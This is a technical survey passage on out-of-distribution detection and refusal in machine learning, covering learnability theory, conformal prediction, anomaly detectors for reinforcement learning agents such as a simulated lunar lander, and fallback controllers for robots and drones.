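PQ learning needs a sample of the new inputs, but most detectors have only the training data. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study when such a detector is still guaranteed to work. They count both accepted OOD inputs and refused ordinary ones as mistakes. Detection is *uniformly learnable* if the number of training inputs needed to bring the mistake rate close to the best possible can be known in advance. It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the algorithm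 always gets that close with enough training inputs, but how many it needs depends on the unknown distributions.

If ordinary and OOD inputs can be identical, no detector can be perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that requiring the two distributions to have disjoint supports (roughly, no possible inputs in common) doesn't solve the problem. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a detector that guards against all of them must refuse most ordinary inputs too.

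They also show that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected mistake rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. With α = 10%, the limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts all inputs is wrong on 10% of them. Further assumptions make detection possible.

| What is known about the inputs | Learnable eventually? | Number of training inputs known in advance? |
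|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| A gap of known size between the supports | Yes | Only if the ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, and a known limit on how sharply either density changes | Yes | Only if the ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, with the ordinary inputs filling a convex region | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
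| The same, and the ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

With a known gap τ, a nearest-neighbour detector accepts an input if and only if it is within τ of a training input. It never accepts an OOD input, but it may need a lot of training data to avoid false refusals. Suppose that images have 10 features, each between 0 and 1, that distance means the largest difference in any one feature, and that τ = 0.1. If ordinary images fill the whole space, covering it takes at least 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, training images. Real images occupy much less of the space, but they also have many more features.

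The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows why some restriction is necessary. No fixed number of training inputs is enough if arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided into ordinary and OOD in every possible way and any probabilities are possible within the supports. The status of the inputs a detector has seen then reveals nothing about the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as gaps between ordinary and OOD inputs. There may be no such gap when the features of the missing disease resemble those of a known condition.

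### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. Suppose the hospital takes 99 labelled X-rays that it didn't use for training and wants the set to include the correct finding 90% of the time. It scores each X-ray as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct finding, and takes the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new X-ray contains every finding with a probability of at least 0.3. A hazy X-ray with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both findings. The hospital can treat any set that doesn't contain exactly one finding as a refusal.

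The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the 99 X-rays and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new X-ray's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee does not cover an X-ray from a new scanner, because that X-ray is not exchangeable with the other 99. If the classifier always gives the correct finding a probability below 0.3 on images from the new scanner, the prediction set never contains the correct finding.

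Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets contain the correct label 90% of the time, but they are useless for the people who most need a warning. A guarantee for every input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

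Their June 2026 method starts with a small labelled sample from the population where the model will operate. It uses part of the sample to train an audit model that predicts whether the original classifier is right, and the rest to set the cutoff. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, the audit model's estimate replaces the classifier's confidence. This keeps the average guarantee and tends to give larger sets for inputs on which the classifier is unreliable.

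A second version adds guarantees for groups of inputs with low or high audit scores. These guarantees cover the truly unreliable inputs only as far as the audit model identifies them. If unreliable inputs make up 10% of all inputs and the audit model puts 1% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee for the unreliable inputs drops from 90% to 79%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, using a tumour classifier trained at one hospital and a new population that included 10% of slides from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled slides, every method reached 90% on average. The standard method fell well short on slides that the classifier often misread. The audited versions did better on these slides without making the sets much larger overall.

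The "unknown" in the title means the method assumes nothing about how the new population differs from the old one. It still requires labels from the new population, which restore exchangeability. The hospital could use those labels to measure the classifier's error rate on the new scanner directly. The audit model also helps the hospital predict which images the classifier will misread.

### Rejection by density ratios

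Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, start from an idealised distribution on which the model would have a low loss, but which stays close to the actual data distribution. They refuse an input when the ratio of the idealised density to the actual one is too low. With one common measure of closeness, and with loss counted as errors, the ratio is

ρ(x) = exp(−p(x)/λ) / Z,

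where p(x) is the chance of error, λ controls how closely the idealised distribution must follow the data, and Z makes its probabilities add up to 1. The ratio falls as p(x) rises, so refusing low ratios is the same as refusing inputs with a high chance of error. With the best possible classifier, this gives Chow's rule. Despite the name, the method doesn't compare training data with deployment data, so it offers no guarantee for the new scanner.

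### Which assumptions can an operator check?

Hospitals and robot operators can check some of these assumptions with ordinary records, but others concern inputs that nobody has collected.

| Assumption or guarantee | Hospital | Robot operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on familiar inputs are rare | Count refusals on held-out X-rays, which needs no labels | Count stops in the training environment |
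| A sample of new inputs is available | Yes, once the new scanner has been running for a while | Only if an expert has already worked in the new environment |
| Future inputs will resemble the sample | Test later batches for drift, after it has begun | The same, although one bad run may already have caused damage |
| Correct answers have not changed | Ask radiologists to label a random sample | Ask the expert what to do in sampled situations |
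| The correct rule belongs to a known, simple class | Find counterexamples, but not proof | Find counterexamples, but not proof |
| A known gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Find counterexamples, but not proof | Find counterexamples, but not proof |

A new scanner is the easiest case, because the hospital can collect images and have some labelled. A fault that develops in the detector plate overnight is much harder, because the hospital has no sample of the faulty images when the first patient arrives. PQ learning and conformal prediction can't yet provide a guarantee for that patient. The nearest-neighbour guarantee could apply, but only if the faulty images are at least as far from the training data as the hospital assumed when it chose τ.

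## What counts as unfamiliar for a reinforcement learning agent?

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it observes next, as with the robots in the previous section. But the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, whereas those robots imitate an expert. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon.

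At each step, the agent receives a *state* of eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and speed, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. It then chooses one of four *actions*: firing the left, main or right engine, or doing nothing. The *policy*, π, is the rule that picks an action based on the state. Here it is a neural network that Mittag and colleagues trained for 210,000 steps, by which time it had mastered the task.

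A *transition* is one step, (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), made up of a state, the agent's action and the next state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of transitions in a whole flight. The *dynamics* of the environment, T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), give the probability of each next state and depend on things like gravity, wind and engine power.

### Why the survey singles out game-playing agents

Yang and colleagues give game-playing programs as an example of agents that are non-transferable by design, and say that such an agent should refuse to act outside its training environment. They don't explain "non-transferable by design", but game-playing programs plausibly fit the description because a game has fixed rules. Developers usually train an agent on the game it will play, so they lose nothing if it can't play another.

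A new environment can change the correct action, which is a stronger argument for refusal. An X-ray of pneumonia still shows pneumonia when it comes from a new scanner. But if gravity doubles, a lander may need to fire its main engine at a height and speed where waiting used to be correct. Because the state is the same as in training, the agent may wrongly repeat the action it learned there.

Yang and colleagues cite two papers here. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) present the strategy game StarCraft II as a challenge for reinforcement learning, and Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019) discuss using an agent's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. These papers provide an example of a game and an approach to detection, so the case for refusing has to rest on arguments like the one about gravity.

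The survey's rule is about refusing new environments, not every new state. A useful game-playing agent has to handle positions that never came up in training. Yang and colleagues write the change of environment as P(X) ≠ P′(X), but if X is the state, P(X) depends on the policy as well as the environment. If developers switch to a policy that descends more slowly, the lander will spend more time at low speeds, which changes P(X) even though the environment is the same.

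### What a check of single states misses

Suppose the lander is falling at a speed of 0.50 and fires its main engine, which normally slows it to about 0.43. If the engine fails, the speed rises to 0.53. The lander often falls at 0.53 on ordinary flights, so a detector that checks one state at a time, as image detectors do, would accept this state. Only the combination of state, action and next state is unusual.

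A sensor delay causes a similar problem. In one test, Mittag and colleagues replaced each state with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed state is a real state from a normal flight, so P(X) hardly changes, but the agent would be acting on outdated information.

The agent's own actions can then make things worse. A lander with a failed engine falls faster than the policy allows for, and after enough steps it may reach a speed that never occurred in training. The fault is easy to detect by then, but it may be too late to prevent a crash.

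It is also hard to tell whether a particular action was wrong. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning usually has no equivalent of a class label to compare with the agent's output. For example, a clumsy engine burn may still end in a good landing. The model-specific definition, under which a model should refuse exactly when it would be wrong, is therefore hard to apply to single actions.

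### Competing definitions

According to Haider and colleagues, the most conservative definition treats any state, transition or whole episode that the agent did not directly encounter in training as unknown. They think this is perhaps the most appealing definition for safety, because developers already know how the agent behaves in familiar conditions.

This reasoning works if the dynamics involve no chance and the state includes everything relevant. A fixed policy that returns to a state from training then takes the same action as before, with the same result. But a lander almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it would refuse at nearly every step. The guarantee fails if gravity has changed, because the same state and action then lead to a different result.

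Practical detectors therefore accept anything similar enough to the training data, and they differ in what they compare.

| What the detector compares | Example of an unfamiliar case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | The lander tilts further than it ever did in training | An engine failure that leads to ordinary speeds |
| Transitions | The lander speeds up after firing its main engine | A rare state in which the lander moves as predicted |
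| Trajectories | The lander rocks from side to side in a new rhythm | A fault that lasts only one step |

Distance is a crude measure of similarity for trajectories. Haider and colleagues describe two new trajectories, one farther from the training data but with the same shape, and one closer but with an entirely different shape. A detector based on distance would treat the second as more familiar. The researchers also consider comparing situations by their expected future reward, but an agent usually has no access to rewards after deployment.

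Other researchers classify the change by its cause. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Nasvytis and colleagues. A *sensory* anomaly alters what the agent observes, as when a sensor becomes noisy, while a *semantic* anomaly alters the dynamics, as when gravity or wind changes. This use of "semantic" is unrelated to semantic shift in classification, where an input belongs to a new class.

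In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) complain that earlier studies never agreed on a definition of out-of-distribution. Some examined randomness in the environment or altered observations, and others examined unfamiliar states or changes in factors such as friction. As a result, detectors designed for one problem could miss another. Those based on the agent's uncertainty missed altered transitions, and those that checked transitions missed unfamiliar states.

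Prashant and colleagues propose two categories. *State-based* OOD execution happens when the agent reaches a state that it rarely visited in training, or one where its action makes little difference to what happens next. *Environment-based* OOD execution happens when the dynamics differ from those in training. To cover both, they call a transition OOD when

Pr(s_{t+1} ≠ E_train[s | s_t, π(s_t)]) > δ,

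where E_train is the average next state in training and δ is a chosen tolerance.

This condition is too strict if taken literally. Suppose gusts of wind push the lander one metre left or right with equal probability, both during training and afterwards. The average next position is then straight below, where the lander never goes, so every transition would count as OOD even though the environment hasn't changed. Prashant and colleagues partly intend this, because they want to count states with very random outcomes as OOD. But such states can be familiar, and rejecting them is closer to ambiguity rejection than to the conservative rule.

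### A guarantee of detection

Prashant and colleagues train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state, given the state before it. They then run the agent in the training environment again, record the reconstruction errors, and set a threshold so that a fraction δ of the errors fall below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues say that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

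The calibration uses only ordinary transitions, so it can't show how large the errors on OOD transitions will be. With a single autoencoder, the guarantee would hold if those errors were at least as large as ordinary ones. With five autoencoders, the guarantee would need a stronger assumption, because all five errors have to reach the threshold.

The guarantee also leads to many false alarms. With δ = 5%, the threshold is so low that a single autoencoder's error would exceed it on about 95% of ordinary steps, raising an alarm each time. With five autoencoders whose errors are independent, all five would exceed it on 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of ordinary steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders to reduce the false-alarm rate. If δ were 95%, false alarms would be rare, but the guaranteed detection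 rate would be only 5%.

The detector did fairly well in experiments, whether or not its guarantee holds. In a lunar lander environment with altered dynamics or randomly disturbed actions, it had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for DEXTER and 0.65 for PEDM, two detectors described below. DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in the other three environments. The paper's overall scores are less useful for comparison because they leave out the tests that each competing detector wasn't designed for.

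### Predicting the next state

PEDM stands for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model". Engineers train several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution, from which the detector draws several possible next states. Its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest of them:

z_t = min_{m,k} ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^{(m,k)}‖²,

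where ŝ_{t+1}^{(m,k)} is the k-th sample from network m. Unlike the familiarity scores in earlier sections, a higher score here means a less familiar input.

In the engine example, suppose the networks predict speeds of 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45. If the engine works and the speed becomes 0.44, the closest prediction is off by 0.01 and the score is 0.0001. If the engine fails and the speed becomes 0.53, the closest prediction is off by 0.08 and the score is 0.0064, or 64 times as high. Taking the minimum makes the test lenient, because a transition gets a low score if even one prediction is close.

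The detector can compute this score only after the action, once it has the next state. A detector based on disagreement between the networks, like the ensembles used for images, could raise an alarm before the agent acts, but it can't detect the engine failure when it happens. The networks will all still predict that firing the engine will slow the lander, and their disagreement may grow only if the failure takes the lander into an unfamiliar state.

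Thresholds need care because a detector makes a decision at every step. A detector that accepts 99% of ordinary steps will still average five false alarms in an ordinary 500-step flight. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM uses the highest score from a held-out set of ordinary transitions as its threshold, which reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real anomalies.

### Patterns over several steps

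Other detectors look for unusual patterns in a window of recent states. For each number in the state, DEXTER (Nasvytis et al., 2024) calculates 794 features of that number's recent values, such as their maximum and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. An isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees that split the data at random, then scores the features. A point counts as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores across the numbers in the state.

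DEEDEE, the detector that Aljaafari and colleagues propose, replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the values in the window. The other measures how similar the latest value, x_w, is to the earlier ones:

k = c · exp(−Σ_{i<w} (x_w − x_i)² / σ²),

where c and σ are constants. Consider a window of ten tilt readings that are all 0, and another in which the readings alternate between −1 and 1. Both have a mean of 0, but the sum in the formula is 0 for the first and 20 for the second, so the similarity feature can separate a steady lander from one that is rocking.

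Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM. Its detection results were mixed, although Aljaafari and colleagues say that it matches or beats current detectors. In 12 tests with noisy observations, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in six, a lower one in five and the same in one. For four kinds of severe change to the dynamics of a simulated robot arm, such as an added force, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. PEDM may have done better because it uses the agent's actions to predict each next state.

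A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own. Let e_t be some measure of error at step t, ν its normal average and κ a small allowance for chance variation. The score is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − κ).

If ν = 1 and κ = 0.5, a lasting rise in the error from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the score at every step, so the score reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps. A single error of 4 adds 2.5, and the score returns to zero after five normal steps. CUSUM should therefore detect lasting changes better than brief faults.

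### Results from OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine types of anomaly. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps each, then tested them on 20 flights for each type of anomaly, with the anomaly starting at step 166.

A detector's scores can change during a normal flight because the end of the flight looks different from the beginning. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated the early part of normal flights from the later part with an AUROC of 0.81. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each abnormal step with the same step of a normal flight. With this comparison, the detector's average AUROC across the nine anomalies fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to guessing.

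The table shows results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each anomaly. The "time-series" detector uses statistics of recent steps, and the "density" detector estimates how common a state is from nearby training states. False alarms are the share of normal steps the detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of abnormal steps. Delay is the average number of steps before the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. A delay of 334 means no alarm came before the flight ended.

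| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all readings | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly drop to zero | Time-series | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shift and vary more | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Engine control sticks on one action | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
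| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements are larger only when the agent fires the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |
| Movements gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

Detectors identified corrupted readings almost perfectly, except for delayed ones. They were worse at detecting changes to the dynamics, especially a change that depended on the agent's action. PEDM had the best average AUROC, at 0.87, but its alarms usually came very late or not at all because its threshold was strict. CUSUM averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, and wasn't the best detector even for the gradual change that should have suited it.

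An operator might reasonably prefer a detector that raises an alarm sooner, even if its AUROC is slightly lower. When every movement became larger, the time-series detector raised an alarm after 27 steps on average and had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 297 steps and 0.93 for PEDM. But a short delay can also be luck. CUSUM raised the fastest alarm for the change tied to the main engine. Its AUROC there was 0.47, so it was probably reacting to something else.

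Detection also depended on the size of the change. When Mittag and colleagues made each movement 15% larger, PEDM's AUROC was 0.61. It reached 0.93 only when movements were 2.2 times their normal size. A conservative agent is supposed to refuse in both environments, but with this detector it would often miss the smaller change.

The density detector's success with the stuck engine control is a little misleading. The fault soon sends the lander into unusual states, and the detector responds to those without comparing the agent's command with what the engine did. In a system that moves more slowly or corrects itself, the same fault might go undetected for longer.

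All these figures come from one policy in one simple simulator, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a worked example of their benchmark. An agent that works from camera images could give quite different results. They also made the five changes to the readings by editing recordings of normal flights, so the agent never reacted to them. On a real flight, it would respond to a noisy sensor by firing its engines at the wrong times, which might make the fault easier to detect and would make it more dangerous. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an anomaly made the lander crash.

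### Harmless and dangerous changes

As with images, how easily a detector recognises a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on a simulated cart balancing a pole. "Light" noise in the observations reduced the agent's reward by 1% and "strong" noise by 50%, but DEEDEE's AUROC was similar for both, at 0.90 and 0.93 in one version of the test.

To study this problem, Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it managed in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box landed on the floor or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

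PEDM and two other detectors each had an average AUROC of about 0.9 when the task was only to tell changed episodes from normal ones. One of the other detectors measured the distance to the nearest training state, and the second used a network with a memory of earlier steps to predict the next few states.

To find out whether an alarm would have helped, Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that had a dangerous drop. They made the arm stop moving at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as in time only if it came before the last step at which stopping would have prevented the drop. On average, that step came 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. The table shows the results for PEDM.

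| Change | Successful episodes | Dangerous drops | AUROC | Drops detected in time | Alarms in episodes without a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
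| Box already moving | 44 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is very sensitive but not very specific, and that it can't establish whether a situation is dangerous. With the sphere, for example, PEDM raised an alarm in nearly every episode, dangerous or not. On average, the other two detectors raised more alarms in harmless episodes and detected fewer dangerous drops in time.

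Under the conservative rule, the alarms in the last column are not false, because all of those episodes took place in a changed environment. The number of successes lost by refusing depends on the change. With the large box, at least 34 of the 48 episodes without a dangerous drop ended in failure anyway, so stopping the robot would have lost little. With the box near the edge of the table, PEDM raised an alarm in 46 of the 88 episodes without a dangerous drop, and the robot would have succeeded in at least 35 of those 46.

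Late alarms are a problem under any definition, but the 29% for the moving box understates how well PEDM did. PEDM was in time for 20 of the 68 dangerous drops, which is about three-quarters of the 27 that stopping the arm could have prevented. The other 41 would have needed a better fallback than stopping, which the next section discusses.

A better detector of this kind still could not recognize the heavy box in advance. The robot observes the positions and movements of the box and gripper but not the box's weight, so a heavy box looks exactly like a normal one until the arm tries to move it. Even a perfectly conservative agent would have to start handling the box before it had any reason to refuse.

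## What should an agent do when it no longer trusts its policy?

When a classifier rejects an X-ray, the patient can usually wait a few minutes for a radiologist to read it. An agent that stops acting may not have that time, because the situation keeps changing. In Haider and colleagues' test with the moving box, stopping the arm could not have prevented most of the dangerous drops.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early paper on accidents in machine learning, gives a similar example. For a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may be "anything but passive", so designers can't assume that doing nothing is harmless.

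When an agent detects that it is out of distribution, the natural response is to ask a person what to do, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be no time and that it may be unclear what to ask. They also consider having the agent switch to a conservative policy, although they knew of no work that had combined this with detecting out-of-distribution failures. The agent could also gather more information first, for example by moving closer to someone it can't hear clearly in a noisy room.

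### Finding somewhere safe to stop

A robot arm on a workbench can usually lock its joints and stay still for as long as necessary. This is a good fallback if the arm isn't holding anything that could fall. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it has to land before it can stop, and landing takes skilled flying and a suitable place. A quadrotor drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out.

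*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for places a drone could stop before an emergency occurs. During normal flight, a vision-language model searches camera images for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and the drone stores their coordinates. The search happens in advance because the model can take several seconds to respond, which would be too slow in an emergency. Another model lists general kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person. When a monitor raises an alarm, the drone plans a path to a stored place, avoiding anything that resembles those dangers.

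Ganai and colleagues also tested the danger check on a legged robot in a room under construction. The check had to classify a person on a ladder as a hazard, even though people and ladders are safe separately. The best version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90%, compared with 87% for the best of three large models that classified each scene on the spot. But the result depended on which model FORTRESS used to compare descriptions. One model reached 97% on artificial boat scenes but only 73% on the robot's data.

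### Handing over to a simpler controller

An agent flying an aircraft can't simply stop when it no longer trusts its policy, so another controller has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, an unverified controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified one as a backup. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches the limits of safe operation. Engineers have since applied this approach to aircraft and spacecraft.

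According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't need to do the same job as the main controller. For example, a delivery drone's backup could land the drone without being able to deliver the parcel.

An agent has to switch to its backup policy while the backup can still succeed. Reachability analysis can show which states a system could reach from its current one. Hodge and colleagues describe a controller by Musau and colleagues that uses this analysis to look a short time ahead and switches to a safety controller if it finds a potentially unsafe scenario. Developers can also require the agent to stay in states from which a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, which can safely dive as long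 as it can pull out in time.

Suppose a drone is diving at 10 metres per second and its backup controller can reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second. The drone needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If detection and handover take one second, it falls another 10 metres first, so detection has to start at least 20 metres above the ground.

This rule depends on danger rather than familiarity, so it allows a strange manoeuvre at 200 metres and interrupts an ordinary one at 19 metres, whereas the conservative rule would do the reverse. But it needs an accurate model of the drone. If worn motors can slow the drone by only 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 30 metres to stop, and if it switches at 20 metres it will hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. An environment may be unfamiliar because the dynamics have changed, so the backup's verification may not apply where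 the agent needs it. A system that detects the worn motors early could trigger a landing before the drone dives.

A separate safety check also lets developers retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible.

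### Switching because a state is unfamiliar

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), an agent controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated electricity network. Several neural networks predict the distribution of future rewards for the agent's chosen action, and their disagreement measures how unfamiliar the situation is. If the disagreement reaches a threshold, an optimisation program takes over and finds the cheapest settings for that period that satisfy the modelled limits on voltage and equipment.

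Zhang collects held-out states in which the agent does clearly worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold low enough that the backup takes over in all but a chosen share of them, such as 5%. This limits missed handovers in similar states but doesn't limit unnecessary ones, so the backup could also take over often when the agent would have done well.

In a simulated network with 907 connection points, this score separated unfamiliar from ordinary conditions with an AUROC of 0.979 using five networks and 0.986 using eleven. A standard density estimate based on the agent's features reached 0.977, so the more elaborate method barely improved detection. Zhang also found that larger disagreement generally went with larger reward losses and more violations of the simulated network's limits, which makes disagreement more useful as a reason to switch.

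The backup could still fail if an attacker falsifies the sensor readings, which is one of the situations Zhang tests. An optimisation program that receives those false readings will find good settings for a network state that doesn't exist. To be safe, the backup would need some independent measurements.

### Asking an expert

An agent can also ask a person or a more capable system to take over. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies when a "novice" agent should do this. The novice has mastered its training tasks but faces unfamiliar ones, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels or blocks of different colours. At each step, either the novice or a simulated expert chooses the action. The rule for choosing between them must be ready before the novice first interacts with the expert.

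The reward at each step is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄ when the expert is in control,

where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is the price of help, between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 100 points in 50 steps, so R̄ = 2. With α = 0.5, each step of help costs 1 point. Leaving everything to the expert then earns 100 − 50 = 50 points. A novice that earns 60 points alone does better than that, and one that earns 85 points with 10 steps of help does better still, with 75.

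Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, scoring each method by its average performance over several penalties for asking for help. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The score combines success with the amount of help used, so a method that asks often and succeeds can tie with one that rarely asks and does worse. An operator with one expert for 20 robots would need to know success and the amount of help separately.

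The comparison is also relevant to the conservative rule, because methods that asked for help when the novice was unsure which action to take did significantly better than Deep SVDD, which flags states far from the training data, in 10 of the 19 environments. Averly and Chao found something similar with images.

But all these methods were too simple, because each asks for help when one score crosses a threshold. In 10 environments, a helper trained by reinforcement learning did substantially better, although only it had access to the expert and the test tasks. The experts were also always available and responded immediately. If a person takes ten seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, so an agent that asks for help also needs something safe to do while it waits.

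Asking for help is particularly valuable when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low ones. An agent with no other information can't find out which is which without risking the bad outcome, but a mentor who knows can show it the right action first.

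An agent that can ask a mentor for help can provably learn to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent asks in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The proof assumes that this knowledge transfers between nearby states, becoming less reliable with distance. Both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, so their averages per step approach zero.

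This can take a very long time. The bound on total lost reward grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the bound on the average loss therefore takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many with one dimension and 262,144 times as many with the lunar lander's eight. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't predict how many questions a real robot would ask.

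### Avoiding unfamiliar actions through training

Developers can also train the policy to avoid unfamiliar actions. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't try anything itself. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target

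y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If a′ never appears in the data, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. The policy prefers actions with high values, so it tends to pick those whose values are too high. The target then passes the mistake on to earlier states. An agent that could try the action would discover the mistake, but an offline agent never does.

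Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty. In its common form, it minimises

½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + α · E[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)],

where the averages are over the recorded data, a_data is the recorded action and α is the strength of the penalty. The sum covers all possible actions, so the logarithm is close to the highest value among them. The penalty is therefore large when an action that is rare or absent in the data looks better than the recorded ones.

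Suppose a lander close to the ground fired its main engine in every recorded flight and earned 5 points from then on. Doing nothing at that height would cause a crash, but no recorded flight shows this, and the network estimates that doing nothing is worth 8 points. With α = 1, lowering that estimate has the following effect.

| | Value of firing the engine | Value of doing nothing | Penalty | Action chosen |
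|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 8 | 3.05 | Do nothing |
| After | 5 | 3 | 0.13 | Fire the engine |

The recorded rewards keep the estimated value of firing the engine near 5, but the penalty can lower the estimate for doing nothing because no data support it. The penalty would also lower that estimate if doing nothing really were worth 8 points, and the agent would then miss the better action.

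### When is the penalty too much?

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a method meant to penalise only the unfamiliar actions that are likely to do harm. DOSER trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. It adds noise to an action and treats the action as unfamiliar if the first model restores it badly. For an unfamiliar action, a third model predicts the next state. DOSER penalises the action if that state is also unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state that would follow the best familiar action. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus.

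On nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping robots, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for CQL, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score. But penalising unfamiliar actions selectively explains little of this difference. When Wang and colleagues used the same detector to penalise every unfamiliar action, the average was still about 91.6. The full method scored 0.1 to 4.2 points higher than this version, depending on the dataset. Removing the penalty from promising actions without adding the bonus made the results worse on three of the nine datasets.

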